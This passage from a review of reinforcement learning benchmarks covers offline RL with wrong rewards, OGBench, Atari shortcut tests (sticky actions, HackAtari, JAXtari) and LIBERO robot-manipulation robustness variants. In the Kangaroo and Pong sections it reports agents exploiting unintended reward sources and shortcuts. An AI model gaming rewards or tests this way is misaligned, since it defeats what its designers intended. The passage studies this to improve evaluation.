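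The table shows the scores for one algorithm, ATAC. "Medium-expert" data are an equal mixture of mediocre and expert behaviour.

| Dataset | Average in the data | Imitation | True rewards | Zeros | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62 | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
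| HalfCheetah, medium | 41 | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

On the Hopper medium data, agents did better with any of the wrong rewards than with the true ones. Even the agents trained to earn as little true reward as possible scored about twice the average in the data.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of two factors, the first of which is pessimism. An offline algorithm can't check what would happen in situations missing from the data, so many algorithms assume the worst about them. The resulting policy avoids actions that could lead to those situations, a tendency Li and colleagues call a survival instinct.

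The second is a bias in the data. A Hopper episode ends when the body falls, so the longest recordings show the best hopping. Because the data stop at a fall, a policy can stay within them for long only by continuing to hop. Avoiding unfamiliar situations is therefore enough to produce good behaviour, whatever the rewards are.

Li and colleagues proved a general version of this. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the recorded reward among policies that never leave the data. If all of these policies are nearly optimal, or if the wrong rewards still favour the good ones, the learned policy will be good.

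The theory also predicts where wrong rewards should hurt. HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps whether the agent runs well or badly. With wrong rewards, ATAC did about as well as imitation on the medium data and much worse on the medium-expert data. The Hopper medium-replay data contain many kinds of behaviour, which give an agent more ways to stay within the data without hopping well. The true rewards made a large difference on that dataset.

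The results are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues used the true score to choose each algorithm's settings separately for every dataset and type of reward. Agents trained on wrong rewards therefore benefited indirectly from the true ones.

When they used wrong rewards, they also deleted the recorded falls from the Hopper and Walker2d data, so that falling would count as unknown. To check the effect of this deletion, they trained agents with the true rewards but without the falls. ATAC's score on Hopper medium hardly changed (88 instead of 85). But the score of another algorithm, CQL, dropped from 81 to 2 on Walker2d medium, almost the same as its score when all rewards were zero. The missing falls can explain that whole failure, so it is little evidence of how much CQL depends on correct rewards.

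Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine control. They measure a dataset's bias by dividing the best possible return by the gap between that return and the worst return obtained with wrong rewards. ATAC's worst score with wrong rewards on Hopper medium is 91.5, which gives a ratio of about 12 if 100 is the best possible score. The ratio for HalfCheetah medium-expert is only 1.7. When the ratio is high, a good score is weak evidence that an algorithm can learn from rewards.

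### D5RL and OGBench

Rafailov and colleagues built D5RL around models of a real four-legged robot and two real robot arms. The arm tasks use camera images with varying objects, lighting and camera angles. Current algorithms did well on walking, but on the realistic arm tasks they didn't reliably beat simple imitation.

In the main version of OGBench (Park and colleagues, 2025), the agent gets a goal instead of a reward, such as a place in a maze or an arrangement of blocks. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) lists the abilities the benchmark is meant to test: planning over long distances, stitching, reaching unseen goals, learning from poor data and coping with randomness. Another version uses ordinary rewards and, according to *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026), has 50 tasks in ten domains. The recordings weren't made for any particular test task, so staying within the data should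 be less useful than in Hopper, because an agent can wander a maze indefinitely without reaching the goal.

The difficulty of the mazes depends on the layout and the body the agent controls. According to *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the medium and large layouts follow D4RL's, while the new giant layout is about twice the size of the large one. The agent can control a point, an ant or a humanoid, which have 2, 8 and 21 degrees of freedom according to *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Researchers can therefore adjust the difficulty of navigation and body control separately.

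Scores from 2026 leave plenty of room for improvement on the harder tasks. In *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best of seven methods guided the humanoid through the giant maze 42% of the time, compared with 12% for the next best. On the data that require stitching, all seven scored 0%, a floor effect. These may not be the best results so far, since each paper compares its own selection of methods. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), published five months later, reports particularly large gains for the humanoid in giant mazes. It also reports a 60% success rate on the robot-arm task scene-play, compared with 51% for the next best method.

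Navigation can be difficult even with the simplest body. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares 13 methods in the large point maze, where the best reached the goal 71% of the time on average over five tasks. Another method, IVL, averaged 48%, but its success rates on the individual tasks were 94%, 0%, 100%, 3% and 44%. The average doesn't show that IVL nearly always succeeds on two of the tasks and almost never on two others.

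## Atari games

Atari 2600 games have been a standard test of reinforcement learning for over a decade. Professional developers made them for human players, so researchers could not have designed them to suit their own methods. But an agent could score well by memorising moves, so researchers added randomness to prevent this. Even agents trained with that randomness often failed when someone changed a detail of the game, including in ways that made it easier for people.

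### Replaying memorised moves

Researchers usually run the games in the Arcade Learning Environment, software that emulates the deterministic Atari console. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used a program they call the Brute to show how an agent can exploit the lack of randomness.

The Brute keeps a tree of every sequence of moves it has tried and the points each one earned. In a deterministic game, one attempt is enough to determine a sequence's exact score. The Brute replays the best sequence it has found, occasionally tries a random move instead, and switches to the new sequence if it earns more. It can do this without recognising objects in the game, such as a ball or an enemy.

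Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN, the neural-network agent that made Atari a popular benchmark in 2015, and with a linear method that used hand-designed image features. After 50 million frames, or about ten days of play, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN and 4,173 for the linear method. It scored about twice as much as either in Space Invaders, but much less than both in Beam Rider, Freeway and Seaquest. In an earlier study with a different protocol, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

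### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to make memorisation fail. At each frame, the software repeats the previous action with a set probability; they recommended 0.25.

A new action then starts late with probability ς = 0.25. The average delay is ς ÷ (1 − ς), or a third of a frame, about 6 milliseconds. A player who watches the screen can easily correct for that, but a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. If the sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that they all happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%.

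The table shows average scores for agents that learned with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

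With sticky actions, the Brute scored 148 in Space Invaders, the same as the standard reference score for random play. DQN's scores changed by at most 11%, but the linear method's fell by up to 19%, so sticky actions may make some games slightly harder even for agents that respond to the screen. *Dopamine* (2018) also reports that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow, but that Rainbow stayed ahead.

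Other ways of adding randomness have drawbacks. Starting each game with a random number of idle moves leaves the rest of the game deterministic, and according to Machado and colleagues, methods like the Brute still do well. Idle moves also make no difference in Freeway. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones prevents memorisation, but it can be unfair. In Q*bert, one wrong move can make the character jump off the pyramid and lose a life. With sticky actions, the agent can usually cancel a dangerous move in time.

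Sticky actions alter only the timing of the agent's moves. The levels, colours and opponents' rules stay the same in training and testing, so an agent can still rely on them.

### What "superhuman" meant

Researchers called an agent "superhuman" if it beat the usual human reference score. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes that score as a beginner's level and proposes using world records instead. It reports records for 58 games, with a median of about 4,400% on the usual scale, where the reference score is 100%.

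Rainbow's published scores had a median of about 200% on the usual scale but only 4.2% on the world-record scale, which also sets random play at 0%. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal for the loss of a life, its median on the world-record scale fell to 2.6%. This drop was almost as large as Rainbow's improvement over DQN when both trained under the same rules.

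World records are a very demanding comparison. A record is the best single game any player has registered, often after hours of play, whereas an agent's score is its average over many games. The agents also had a different objective, because researchers limited every reward during training to between −1 and 1 so that all games would be on a similar scale. In Bowling, this made it better for the agent to knock down pins one by one than to bowl a strike, so its low score partly reflects what it had learned to maximise.

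Toromanoff and colleagues also found a ceiling effect in games whose points have no obvious limit. Researchers typically stopped each episode after 30 minutes. In Atlantis and Video Pinball, several of the best agents survived that long and finished with almost the same score. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, their improved version of Rainbow kept playing Asteroids indefinitely in all five training runs, while ordinary Rainbow never did. Even without the limit, the improved version's median score was only 3.1%, and it beat the world record in four of the 58 games.

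In Asterix, the emulator's score counter goes back to zero at a million points, so an agent that reaches a million can end with a lower score than a weaker agent.

### Human-level scores and saturation

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human reference in all 57 games of the usual Atari suite. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's scores after 90 billion frames of training, or about 47 years of continuous play.

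The next milestone was fast learning. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) describes EfficientZero, an agent that learned each of 26 games from two hours of play. Its median score was 116% of the human reference and its mean was 190%, but it beat the reference in only 14 of the 26 games.

Castro says further gains have become so hard to achieve that many people regard the suite as saturated, though he still considers the games useful for research. Individual games differ a lot, however. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports the scores of a newer agent, MEME, after 200 million and one billion frames. In Surround, which a player wins with ten points, its average margin rose from 9.64 to 9.82. In Alien, its score rose from about 41,000 to 84,000. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that agents were still far from superhuman when compared with world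 records.

### Making the games easier

An agent can beat the human reference score and still depend on details of the game that never change. HackAtari, a collection of over 200 modified Atari games, lets researchers test for this dependence. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while the game is running. It can stop the cars in Freeway or remove the enemies in Kangaroo.

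*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* used 32 of these variations across 17 games. The researchers tested six kinds of agent that learn from screen images: PPO, IMPALA, DQN and three algorithms derived from DQN. The agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames, with a sticky-action probability of 25%, and then played the modified games without further training.

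In Pong, an agent can learn a shortcut that still works with sticky actions. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position nearly always indicates the ball's height. An agent can therefore return the ball by following the opponent's paddle. In the modified version, the opponent stands still after hitting the ball and moves again once the agent has returned it. The ball behaves as before, so this change shouldn't make it harder to hit.

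DQN normally won Pong by 19 points and PPO by 18, but both lost the modified game by 15. The shortcut had been hard to notice because maps of which parts of the image influenced the agent's choices highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that was tracking the ball.

The table shows typical scores for PPO and IMPALA, and average scores for the people who took part in the same study.

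| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent pauses | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 | −15 | −12 |
| Freeway: cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 | 18 | 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks lined up and still | 301 | 9 | 281 | 0 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
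| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 | 8 | 10 |
| Boxing: red player | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 | 238 | 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 3,652 | 631 | 997 | 674 |

Every kind of agent did worse on average after the games were changed, though some changes raised an agent's score. In Star Gunner, for instance, DQN's score quadrupled when the flying enemies stood still.

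### The control study with people

A drop in score would mean little if the modified games were simply harder. To check this, the researchers recruited 160 people online and kept the results of the 128 who finished, played actively and had no technical problems. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a modified version for another 15. The study covered 15 games with one modification each, so each game had only about eight or nine players.

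The researchers measured how much each score changed relative to random play:

change = [(changed score − random score in the changed game) − (original score − random score in the original game)] ÷ |original score − random score in the original game|

Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO's margin over random play fell 85%, from 38.6 points in the original to 5.6 in the modified version. People's margin rose 55%, from 5.4 points to 8.4.

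By this measure, people improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. The agents' performance in Ms. Pac-Man dropped much more than people's did.

These results are good evidence that most of the changes did not make the games harder for people, but weaker evidence of how much easier the games became. Everyone played the original first, so part of the improvement could come from practice. The participants could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the modified game, whereas the agents could not. In Asterix, people's average score rose from 1,358 to 20,384, but random play also earned nine times as much in the modified version, presumably because the items were worth more points. The formula subtracts the random score but doesn't adjust for a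 change in how many points each item is worth.

The participants' scores were also mostly well below the usual human reference. Their average of −15 in Pong is a human-normalised score of 16%. In the modified Boxing game, PPO's score of −1 was no worse than theirs. The study therefore shows that people adapt to changes better than agents do, but not that they always play the modified games better.

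### Agents that coped better

IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game at once, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Its average on the modified games was still superhuman because it often started far above the human reference. When the paddle and ball in Breakout turned red, its score fell by 75%, to 76 points, which is still about 2.6 times the human level. The average across games leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so a few huge scores did not raise it above human level.

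IMPALA's Pong results are more informative about shortcuts. It won the original game by only 9 points but still won by 6 when the opponent paused. The researchers suggest that its network, its varied training data or its smoother updates may explain why it copes better, but they did not test these separately.

Some other agents receive information about objects instead of the raw image. SCoBots, for example, use decision trees to choose actions based on properties such as an object's position. They had the smallest average loss, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected the object-based agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses.

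The form of the input mattered even with the same learning algorithm. One group of PPO agents, which saw the objects with the background removed, won ordinary Pong by 18 points, like the image-based PPO agents, but also won the modified version by 12. Training against a predictable opponent therefore doesn't always make an agent depend on that opponent's paddle.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar input

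An agent that fails when a game is made easier may have relied on a shortcut. But the change may also have produced images or situations unlike any in its training, or removed its usual source of points. Human players' results can't distinguish between these explanations.

In an earlier experiment that serves as a control, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (*HackAtari*, 2024) trained some PPO agents on the original games and others directly on the modified ones, for 10 million frames each.

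| Game and change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on changed | Trained and tested on changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent pauses | 16 | −13 | 18 |
| Boxing: player has one arm | 91 | 2 | 82 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

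In the first four games, PPO did well when trained on the modified version, so the drops in score came from training on the original and not from the difficulty of the modified version. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, PPO scored zero even when it had trained on the modified version, which people found easier. Without enemies or barrels, the agent has to get much further before it earns any points, and random exploration never took it that far. A score of zero in these games is therefore poor evidence that the agent learned a shortcut.

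The agents trained on the original Kangaroo had mostly learned to fight enemies instead of rescuing the joey. Fighting earned them thousands of points, which they could no longer get once the enemies were removed. Toromanoff and colleagues had observed similar behavior in 2019, when agents collected easy rewards on Kangaroo's first level and never tried to reach the next. The agents had learned to earn points in ways the game's designers did not intend.

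The size of a loss is a poor guide to how much the game itself has changed, because unfamiliar images alone can also cause losses as large as those in the HackAtari study. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested image-based PPO agents after shifting the picture on the screen. The rules and the arrangement of the objects stayed the same, but the average score fell from 1,644 to 277 in Alien and from 578 to 22 in Amidar. Agents that received the objects' relative positions lost almost nothing in Alien and about 12% or less in Amidar. In contrast, a HackAtari modification of Alien did not lower the image-based agents' average score (1,908 compared with 1,644, with a wide spread).

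When an agent fails on a changed image, naming the cue it relied on and testing that cue directly is more useful than calling the cue a shortcut. An object's position on the screen could also be called a shortcut, since it helps predict the right action in training but not after the picture moves. But almost any failure on a changed image would then count as a shortcut, and the term would no longer identify what went wrong.

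Pong comes closest to such a test. The researchers broke the link between a specific cue, the opponent's position, and the ball without changing the ball itself. Earlier work had found that hiding the opponent also made agents miss the ball. But agents trained on ordinary Pong rarely see a paddle far from the ball's height, so the sight could disrupt their play in other ways. Recording the agent's movements would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that follows the opponent should move to the height where the opponent has stopped, whereas general confusion should produce more varied mistakes.

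### JAXtari

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) makes such controls much faster to run. It rewrites more than 45 Atari games so that thousands of copies can run on one graphics processor. An agent can train on 100 million steps in under an hour from images, or in under 17 minutes from information about objects. Researchers can also change parts of the games that HackAtari could not, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo.

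The team trained PPO on 15 of the rewritten games and tested it on modified versions. Scores fell in most cases, including when the change simplified the game or only altered how objects looked. This suggests that the earlier losses were not just a side effect of editing the console's memory. Several of the same researchers carried out both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

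Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications change a game's goal, difficulty or best strategy, which makes a drop in score hard to interpret. They recommend separately reporting changes to appearance, game dynamics and rewards, and distinguishing easier variants from harder ones. They also suggest training agents on many randomly varied versions of a game, so that colours and positions no longer reliably predict the right action.

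## Robot manipulation

Several groups have tested simulated robot arms the way the HackAtari team tested Atari agents, by changing the environment after training to see whether the policies still succeed. The LIBERO benchmark is saturated because the leading policies nearly always succeed on it. When researchers move an object or the camera, or change the arm's starting pose, some of these policies still do well and others fail almost completely.

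### LIBERO and its test protocol

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *LIBERO*, a set of 130 simulated household tasks, to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and loses access to the data from earlier ones. Each task has a written instruction and 50 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering the arm remotely.

Most researchers now use only 40 of these tasks and drop the lifelong part, so a policy can learn many tasks at once. The 40 tasks form four groups of ten:

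- In Spatial, the robot puts a bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, and the instruction identifies the right one by its location.
- In Object, it picks up a different named object in each task and puts it in a basket.
- In Goal, all ten tasks share one scene and differ only in what the robot has to do there.
- In Long, each task takes several steps.

A policy attempts each task 50 times, for a total of 2,000 episodes. Developers may also use these episodes to decide which version of a policy to report. *StarVLA* (2026), for example, describes testing a network every 10,000 training steps and reporting the earliest version with the best average, which biases the score slightly upward.

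*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test scenes have the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal as the demonstrations, and only the starting positions differ slightly. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) measured the differences in target position for the ten Object tasks. In six, the target is in the same place in all 50 test scenes, less than a millimetre from where it stood in the demonstrations. In the other four, it moves by at most 1.9 cm.

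### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Most of the policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Many of them learn only by imitating the demonstrations, so their scores are not reinforcement learning results. The benchmark's weaknesses affect both kinds of training, however.

Some developers then improve an imitation policy with reinforcement learning. *VLA-RL* (2025) reports an average success rate of 81.0% for a version of the policy OpenVLA trained this way, up from 76.5% with imitation alone. In *FluxVLA Engine* (2026), the same approach raised a small policy's success rate on the Long tasks from 66.2% to 76.2%, but further training lowered it to 74.2%.

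Stronger policies leave little room for such gains. RIPT-VLA applies reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 97.5% on LIBERO, compared with 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. Even if reinforcement learning had made the policy much better, its score could have risen by at most 2.9 points.

### LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO-PRO, published by Zhou and colleagues in October 2025, changes the objects' colour, texture or size, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA and two policies from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and its successor π0.5. Success rates above 90% on LIBERO fell to 0.0% under some changes of position or task. In the Goal group, for instance, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when the objects' starting positions changed, while π0.5 succeeded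 38% of the time.

In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" barely changed the robot's movement.

These examples suggest that the policy had learned to reach for a location largely regardless of what was there. But they are individual cases without success rates, and some have no correct response. The demonstrations never show a robot declining an impossible request, so even a policy that detected that the bottle was missing would not have been trained to respond to its absence.

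Checking whether failure depends on how far an object has moved is a harder test of the memorisation explanation. Success rates for OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once an object had moved by more than 0.2 units on the simulator's scale, while π0.5's did not reach zero until about 0.4. π0.5, the stronger policy, evidently learned something more flexible than a fixed reach, but only within a limited area.

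### A reasoning model trained in simulation

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy without demonstrations, starting from Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose language model that can also process images. In each round, the model receives camera images, reasons in text and outputs the next position of the robot's hand. Ordinary control software then moves the arm. The only reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

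Training raised the new model's success rate on LIBERO from 1.6% to 74.4%. GPT-6 Astra, tested through the same interface, scored 80.6% at its highest reasoning setting and 49.3% at medium. All of these scores are far below that of π0.5, which learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task. The table compares π0.5 with the new model on LIBERO and on four of the changes LIBERO-PRO makes to it.

| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
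|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Objects restyled | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Objects' positions swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Different task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Average of the four changes | 53.3% | 62.1% |

π0.5 hardly suffers as long as the demonstrated movement is still the right one. It fails when the movement has to change. The reasoning model loses something under every change but never collapses, so a 22.5-point deficit on LIBERO becomes an 8.8-point lead on LIBERO-PRO.

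The comparison can't establish that reinforcement learning caused this, because the two policies also differ in size, in what they learned beforehand and in whether they reason before each move. Tang and colleagues did not train the same language model by imitation, which would have separated these factors. Reasoning clearly matters, since the model's LIBERO score drops to 21.9% at a low reasoning setting. Tang and colleagues also took the π0.5 figures from earlier studies instead of running their own tests.

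After further training on two tasks from the newer benchmark RoboDojo, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled. The untrained language model failed in all 30.

### LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues released LIBERO-Plus in the same month as LIBERO-PRO. It contains 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, with seven kinds of perturbation:

- the camera's distance, position or angle
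- the arm's starting pose
- the wording of the instruction
- the lighting
- the textures of the background and table
- noise in the camera images, such as blur or fog
- the layout, with extra objects on the table or the target in a different place

The table shows success rates for two policies from the original study and two that other teams tested in 2026. The ABot-M0 results are from *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and the SimpleMemVLA results are from *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026). All four policies were trained only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations or tasks.

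| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | ABot-M0 | SimpleMemVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 97.1% | 97.5% | 96.75% | 97.5% |
| Camera | 56.4% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 76.9% |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9% | 31.2% | 60.8% | 68.4% |
| Instruction | 79.5% | 77.6% | 83.9% | 68.6% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| Background | 93.3% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Image noise | 75.8% | 73.5% | 90.2% | 74.2% |
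| Layout | 74.2% | 74.2% | 79.1% | 78.0% |
| All variants | 69.6% | 68.4% | 80.0% | 78.4% |

Changes to the camera and the arm's starting pose lowered success rates the most in the original study. π0, which scored 94% on LIBERO, succeeded only 6% of the time when the arm started in a different pose. RIPT-VLA did no better than OpenVLA-OFT under any kind of change, so reinforcement learning on the ordinary tasks did not visibly improve its robustness.

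Fei and colleagues traced some of the differences to a second camera on the robot's wrist. Many of the policies use this camera, which moves with the arm and sees the object from close up. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without it scored 10.4% under camera changes instead of 56.4%. When they blacked out only the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero. The wrist camera therefore explains much of the resistance to changes in lighting.

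The mild effect of rewording is less reassuring given that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. It could identify the task from the scene alone. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, it usually went for the original target, and its success rate fell almost to zero. A high score on these tasks is therefore not evidence that a policy follows instructions.

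Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials of each combination of two changes with OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found that success fell further than it would if the effects were independent. For example, if each change alone leaves a policy with 80% of its original successes, independent effects would leave 64% when both occur together. Conditions in real kitchens and warehouses rarely change one at a time, so scores for single changes probably overstate performance there.

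### Separating policies that tie on LIBERO

ABot-M0 and SimpleMemVLA differ by 15 successes in 2,000 on LIBERO, too few to say which is better. On LIBERO-Plus, ABot-M0 leads by 1.6 points, a difference large enough to detect with 10,030 variants, at least for these two trained networks. The scores for each kind of change are more informative. SimpleMemVLA scores higher when the camera is moved, while ABot-M0 scores higher when images are noisy or instructions are reworded.

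Policies with nearly equal scores on LIBERO can be much further apart on LIBERO-Plus. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists eight policies that score from 96.7% to 98.6% on LIBERO and from 49.1% to 76.2% on LIBERO-Plus. Fast-WAM scores slightly higher than OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO but 20 points lower on LIBERO-Plus, where it has the lowest score of the eight.

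LIBERO-Plus also sorts its variants into five levels of difficulty, based on how often four reference policies succeeded. SimpleMemVLA's success rate falls steadily across them:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMemVLA | 90.5% | 88.1% | 83.4% | 74.3% | 56.3% |

Variants that were hard for the reference policies were therefore generally hard for this newer one too. But the levels depend on the policies of 2025, so they could go out of date, as StarCraft's "super hard" label did.

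### Whether the altered scenes are solvable

Some changes alter the task itself. In LIBERO-PRO's new-task test, the demonstrated movement is deliberately wrong, so a policy that learned one movement per scene will fail. The result matters if a robot must follow new instructions, but the test measures a different ability from coping with a repainted bowl. An average of the two scores is hard to interpret.

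A moved object might also be out of reach or awkward to grasp, in which case even a good policy would fail. Ide and colleagues controlled for this when they shifted the target in the Object tasks by 4 to 12 cm. They kept only the 27 of 50 placements where a separate policy succeeded at least 75% of the time, then tested five other policies on them.

| Policy | Standard placements | Shifted placements |
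|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| SmolVLA, also trained on LIBERO-Plus data | 98.5% | 61.0% |
| SmolVLA | 94.3% | 36.9% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| π0 | 87.3% | 12.9% |

Impossible placements can't explain the failures, since another policy usually succeeded on the same placements. X-VLA and π0.5 score almost the same on the standard test but differ by 67 points on the shifted one. The claim that LIBERO scores reflect memorisation therefore fits X-VLA and π0 well but π0.5 poorly, at least for shifts of a few centimetres.

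A ceiling effect can also hide damage. When Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on scripted demonstrations of single tasks, its success rate on one task stayed at 100% at the standard placements but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% at the shifted ones. Training on the benchmark's own human demonstrations instead caused a much smaller loss, 6.6 points on average, which was also not visible in the standard score.

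### Other causes of a lower score

A drop in score doesn't show what caused it, even when the change to the benchmark is labeled. In 8,493 of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, the software adds the perturbation's settings to the instruction. An instruction to pick up the soup may end with "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381", so a test of a new camera angle also tests how the robot handles stray text.

Ide and colleagues reran the variants without the extra text. Eight of ten policies changed by at most 8.2 points, but the two versions of SmolVLA improved by 18 to 52 points, depending on the task group. The SmolVLA version trained on LIBERO-Plus data went from 7.3% to 59.0% on the Object variants. Both versions can follow a different instruction when they get one, so they do use the text. Irrelevant words disrupt them, which is almost the opposite of OpenVLA-OFT's problem.

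Scores also depend on how often the policy uses new images. These policies plan a batch of movements from each set of images. With its public settings, π0.5 carries out 50 movements open-loop (two and a half seconds of action) before it uses new images. When Ide and colleagues made it do so after every ten movements, its success rate rose from 85.7% to 98.2% at the standard placements and from 40.2% to 89.5% at the shifted ones. Part of an apparent failure to generalise can therefore come from a setting that anyone can change without retraining the policy.

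Errors in the records matter less. *RoboSeed* found duplicate results for 101 variants, three of which had conflicting success labels. ABot-M0's total is 80.01% if all three count as failures and 80.04% if they count as successes. However, each variant gets only one attempt, so the data can't show whether a policy fails on a variant every time or only occasionally. *RoboSeed* also warns that the kinds of change differ in severity, so a low score for camera changes may mean that the policy is sensitive to the camera or that the benchmark moves the camera a long way.

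### Headroom on the altered benchmarks

The best overall score on LIBERO-Plus in these studies is 87.8%, from *ΔWAM* (2026) in October 2026, compared with OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6% a year earlier. The original LIBERO-Plus study didn't include π0.5, which was 2.1 points behind the best score in the *ΔWAM* comparison. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts π0.5 at 84.6%. Tang and colleagues date its published LIBERO results to September 2025, so a policy capable of about 85% probably existed before LIBERO-Plus came out, and the best score may have risen by only a few points since then.

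Small leads also need caution for another reason. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested its own policies on a sample of 1,506 variants, 15% of the full set, but compared them with scores from the original study that cover the full set. With a sample of that size, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about two points.

Parts of LIBERO-Plus are already close to a ceiling. Several 2026 policies succeed in 94% to 98% of the variants with changed lighting or backgrounds, and *ΔWAM* reports 96.2% for changes to the arm's starting pose, which had been the hardest kind. *ΔWAM* also reports that moved cameras and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult. Combining the best score for each kind of change across these studies gives about 92%, so a policy with all of those strengths would score about four points above the current best. It is unknown how much of the remaining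 8% is solvable.

Training on the perturbations can also bring scores closer to the ceiling. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings from altered scenes, which raised its overall score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% for new starting poses. A high score after such training shows that the policy can handle the kinds of change in its training data, but is weaker evidence about other kinds.

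LIBERO-PRO has more headroom, mostly on swapped positions and new tasks, where even the reasoning model succeeds less than 60% of the time. On restyled objects and reworded instructions, π0.5 is near the ceiling at about 96%.

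## Reinforcement learning of language models

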